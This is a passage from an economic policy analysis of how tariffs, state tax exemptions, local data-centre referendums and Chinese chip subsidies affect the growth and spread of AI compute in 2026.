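At the 15% tariff rate the company would otherwise pay, the savings over four years of construction come to $7.2 billion, nearly a third of the cost of a plant like the one TSMC is considering in Texas. The government would not have to ask Congress for this money, because it is giving up revenue from a tariff it imposes itself.

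In the example, the company loses $720 million a year in relief when it completes the plant, so the allowance gives it a reason to finish slowly or to begin another one. American officials limit the larger allowance to an approved construction period, which should prevent the worst delays.

The relief will be worth far less if other companies that import servers and phones can't use TSMC's allowance, because most of TSMC's chips enter the United States inside those products. Taiwan's government has also negotiated exemptions for materials and equipment for the new American plants, and for Taiwanese suppliers that have not invested in the United States themselves. In udn's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*, Taiwanese chip companies said last year's tariffs had little real effect on them, because they sell mainly to assemblers, whose customers work out the cost of duties on the finished product.

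So far the relief is worth almost nothing because the United States has not announced the wider chip tariff, as The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US* (2026) reported in late November. The Commerce Department plans a similar tariff offset for any company that invests in American chip production. The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) advises companies to work out now how their production commitments could affect their future tariffs. A threatened tariff can therefore attract investment before anyone pays it, but only while companies believe the United States will impose it.

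Buyers of compute gain less than chipmakers do. If some chips enter duty-free and others carry a 15% tariff, and buyers need both, the more expensive chips set the price and the companies with duty-free allowances keep the difference as profit.

### State tax exemptions for servers

American states compete for data centres mainly by waiving sales tax on the equipment inside them. More than 35 states offer this exemption or a similar one, according to *States That Gave Data Centers Billions in Tax Breaks*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The tax is often 6% or 7%, and operators replace their servers every few years, so the exemption is worth more to a data centre than to most other buildings. The accounting firm EY estimated that a data centre's effective tax rate at the end of 2025, after incentives, was 1.2% in Ohio and 16.9% in California.

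Texas has one of the largest data centre subsidy programmes. According to the Texas Comptroller's *State Sales Tax Exemption for Qualifying Data Centers*, a company that invests $200 million over five years and creates 20 jobs is exempt for 10 to 15 years from state sales tax, normally 6.25%, on servers, cooling equipment, software and electricity. A $500 million project that creates 40 jobs is exempt from both state and local sales tax for 20 years. The exemption is politically contentious partly because 40 jobs is very few for an investment of that size.

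Suppose the $1 billion data centre from the earlier tariff example, which includes $780 million of computing equipment, is built in a state with a 6.25% sales tax and no exemption. Before the tariff, the builder owes $48.75 million in sales tax. The 25% tariff adds $156 million to the price of the equipment, which raises the sales tax to $58.5 million. The total cost rises 15.8%, from $1,048.75 million to $1,214.5 million. If the state responds by exempting the equipment, the total is $1,156 million, 10.2% above the original cost. With an elasticity of 1, the exemption shortens the delay to the company's compute from 1.9 months to 1.3.

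An existing sales tax exemption does not offset a tariff. A builder in Texas pays no sales tax before or after the tariff, so the tariff raises its costs by the full 15.6%. States can offset a federal tariff only by increasing their current subsidies, and most are reducing them.

The exemptions cost far more than legislators expected. Texas first estimated that its programme would cost $14.6 million in the two-year budget of 2014–15. It now expects a cost of $3.3 billion for 2028–29, which implies nearly $53 billion of exempt purchases. Ohio's exemption cost more than $1.5 billion last year, over ten times the original estimate, and Governor Mike DeWine stopped taking new applications in May. New Jersey cancelled the remaining half of a $500 million tax credit. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, kept its exemption but began taxing the electricity that data centres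 use.

On 9 November, the first day they could, Texas legislators filed at least five bills to repeal the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. The National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption* reports that 23 of the Senate's 31 members and members-elect signed the same bill within hours. That bill would end the exemption even for the 138 data centres that already have it, while a House bill would let them keep it until it expires.

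Auditors had checked 20 of the exempt Texas data centres by July and found that six had broken the conditions. At least four had created too few jobs, one was too small and one had lost its power contract, according to testimony reported by The Texas Tribune (2026). Companies that break the conditions have to repay the tax.

If Texas repealed its exemption, the builder in the example would pay 4.9% more, the same increase as under a tariff of about 8%. That would delay its compute by about 19 days if it stayed in Texas. It might instead move to Indiana or Wyoming, which have kept their exemptions, in which case the country's compute would hardly change.

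For the same reason, it is uncertain how much compute the exemptions add. In estimates for a fiscal note on a Texas bill to widen the exemption, the comptroller assumed that most of the data centres would come to the state anyway. The extra revenue from the rest was "substantially less" than the tax lost on those that would have come without the exemption. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, disagrees and told senators that repeal would threaten Texas's position as the top market for new construction. Both may be right, since an exemption can decide which state gets a data centre without affecting whether a company builds one.

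### Local votes against data centres in 2026

Many American voters oppose data centres regardless of the taxes the centres pay. In April, Port Washington, a small city in Wisconsin, voted about two to one to restrict future data centres. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes the vote as the first of its kind. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 27 restrictions that passed, including five complete bans and 12 partial bans, and 13 measures in favour of data centres that failed.

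By 20 November the tally for the year was 53 of 54 measures, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). The measures mostly came from residents who were already opposed, so the near-unanimous result reflects opinion in places with a proposed data centre more than opinion across the country.

Some of the 2026 votes on data centres were about subsidies. Perry, Ohio, now requires developers that want certain tax incentives for very large data centres to give the community financial guarantees. Clarksville, Arkansas, scheduled a vote for 1 December on up to $50 billion in industrial development bonds for data-centre equipment (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). The company normally repays such bonds, and the city contributes by accepting an agreed payment in place of property tax.

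The most common limit in the Midwest was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). These town caps conflict with federal policy. The January tariff exempts H200s for data centres only if the project adds more than 100 megawatts, so a data centre that meets a typical cap does not qualify.

The bans cover few places, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. Developers can build in a neighbouring county instead. Owners of existing data centres may benefit, since scarcer capacity raises rents. But companies have noticed the opposition. La Nación's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, an Associated Press report, says they now promise to take fewer public subsidies or pay communities more.

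State governments can cause much longer delays than local voters. In August the governor of Texas paused approvals for data centres to connect to the state's main grid until officials finish an audit, which they expect to do in December. A project waiting for approval therefore loses about four months, twice the delay that a 25% tariff on its hardware would cause. About 410 gigawatts of large projects were waiting to connect in April, 87% of them data centres. Companies will never build most of these, but the queue is more than 40 times the 9 gigawatts that Pilz and colleagues projected for the leading AI supercomputer of 2030. Where developers are waiting for power, a tax exemption raises their profits without adding compute.

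### Conditions on expansion in China

A subsidy can slow the spread of compute if it limits the recipient's expansion in other countries. Companies that take CHIPS grants agree not to expand advanced chip production in China or other "countries of concern" by more than 5% for ten years. For older chips the limit is 10%, with an exception for plants that mainly serve the local market. The government can reclaim the whole grant from a company that breaks these limits.

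The condition affects Samsung and SK Hynix most, since both have large memory plants in China. It probably has little effect on China's AI compute. Export controls already keep out the machines needed to make leading-edge chips, and the memory the two firms make there goes mostly into phones and computers. The rule limits added factory space and wafer output, so companies can still make more memory by fitting more onto each wafer. If the two firms hold back on expansion, Chinese memory makers with their own state funding are eager to take their customers.

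Conditions attached to tariff relief may matter more. Unauthorised exports of AI chips to China are not currently a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors have had to charge suspected smugglers under other laws. In October the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said the government would add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled goods and make shipping them to China a criminal offence, partly because of commitments in the trade agreement with the United States. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* (2026) gives no starting date. Taiwan makes most accelerators and many of the servers, so its prosecutors could reach traders that American courts can't.

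### Subsidies for weaker domestic chips

China's government subsidises data centres that use Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several provinces with cheap power, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. Data centres with foreign chips do not qualify. Reuters reported the same month that Beijing had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete. Some cities also give small firms vouchers towards the cost of renting compute.

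The electricity discount is large enough to offset the domestic chips' higher power consumption. The Financial Times put their power use at 30% to 50% above that of Nvidia's H20 for the same output. With electricity at half price, a data centre on domestic chips pays 25% to 35% less for power than one running H20s on full-price electricity.

Cheap power does not increase the supply of chips. American officials estimated in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Its main model, the Ascend 910C, has a TPP of about 12,000, so 200,000 of them would equal about 152,000 H200s. Bloomberg later reported a plan to make 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, equal to about 456,000 H200s. If 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong this autumn, Beijing was keeping out more compute than Huawei planned to make all year.

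In the short run, favouring domestic chips very probably slows the growth of compute in China. Chinese officials are betting that it will speed growth later, because guaranteed customers give Huawei and its suppliers money and experience. If refusing foreign chips halved China's compute at first but raised its growth from 2.5-fold to 3-fold a year, China would need 3.8 years to catch up with the compute it would otherwise have had. If growth rose only to 2.6-fold, it would need almost 18 years.

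### Scarce inputs

Subsidies can also slow the spread of compute by drawing scarce inputs into other products. Most of the new plants in Europe, Japan and India are unlikely to do this because they make older chips on machines that AI chipmakers don't compete for, although they do hire from the same small pool of engineers. Rapidus is more likely to do so, as it needs ASML's most advanced lithography machines and has yet to win large customers.

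The effect could be strongest in memory. Micron estimates that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and the same firms make both. Suppose high-bandwidth memory uses a fifth of all memory wafers, and a government subsidy for phones and computers raises demand for ordinary memory by 1%. If manufacturers met that demand entirely by converting high-bandwidth lines, output of high-bandwidth memory would fall by 4%, which would delay AI compute by about two weeks if memory were the bottleneck. China has subsidised phone purchases since 2025, but manufacturers have been moving lines towards AI memory, where profits are higher, and phone makers have had to pay more for ordinary memory.

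### Restrictions, subsidies and China's AI industry

Critics argue that the American controls backfired by giving China the reason to build its own AI industry, in both models and chips.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) measured how often developers made their own working copies (forks) of software projects related to language models. In the weeks around major American policy announcements, forks rose by 0.143 per project per week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The difference was largest around the chip controls. Chinese research also shifted after 2022 towards methods that need less compute, such as compressing models.

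These results fit the critics' account but do not prove it. The increase amounts to one extra fork, or copy, per project every seven weeks, and forking is free. The first big controls, in October 2022, came only weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made developers everywhere more interested in language models. Chinese developers also had reason to choose open models because American companies do not offer their best models in China. Jin and colleagues also note that China's government was encouraging open-source software long before the controls, and they describe their findings as associations.

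The model makers' success is weak evidence that the subsidised chips work well, because DeepSeek trained its best-known models on Nvidia chips and Moonshot seems to depend on them too.

China's Big Fund had been investing in chips for eight years when the American export controls of 2022 came into force, and Chinese internet companies had kept buying Nvidia's accelerators throughout. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said it once had 95% of the Chinese market, though he has campaigned against the controls. Sales of Chinese accelerators took off only when buyers could no longer count on American ones. Revenue at Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, rose more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025, to 2.9 billion yuan ($400 million). This suggests that Chinese chipmakers had capital from subsidies but won customers because of the restrictions. American policy was not the only cause,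 because Beijing also pressed companies to avoid Nvidia.

But the controls held the same firms back. Huawei and Cambricon both lost access to TSMC and now have to use Chinese plants that lack the newest lithography machines. Chinese accelerator makers are also short of high-bandwidth memory, which American export controls have covered since December 2024. Without the controls, Huawei would have had better chips to sell, but fewer buyers would have had to consider them. China's total compute would almost certainly have been larger, at least until now, because its companies could also have bought from Nvidia.

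Chinese companies' purchases are the best sign of how good domestic chips are. Several of the largest companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s this year, despite their government's wishes, and the rent in the disputed Qingyang contract was several times the American rate. Few companies would go to that trouble or expense if they could get equally good chips from Huawei.
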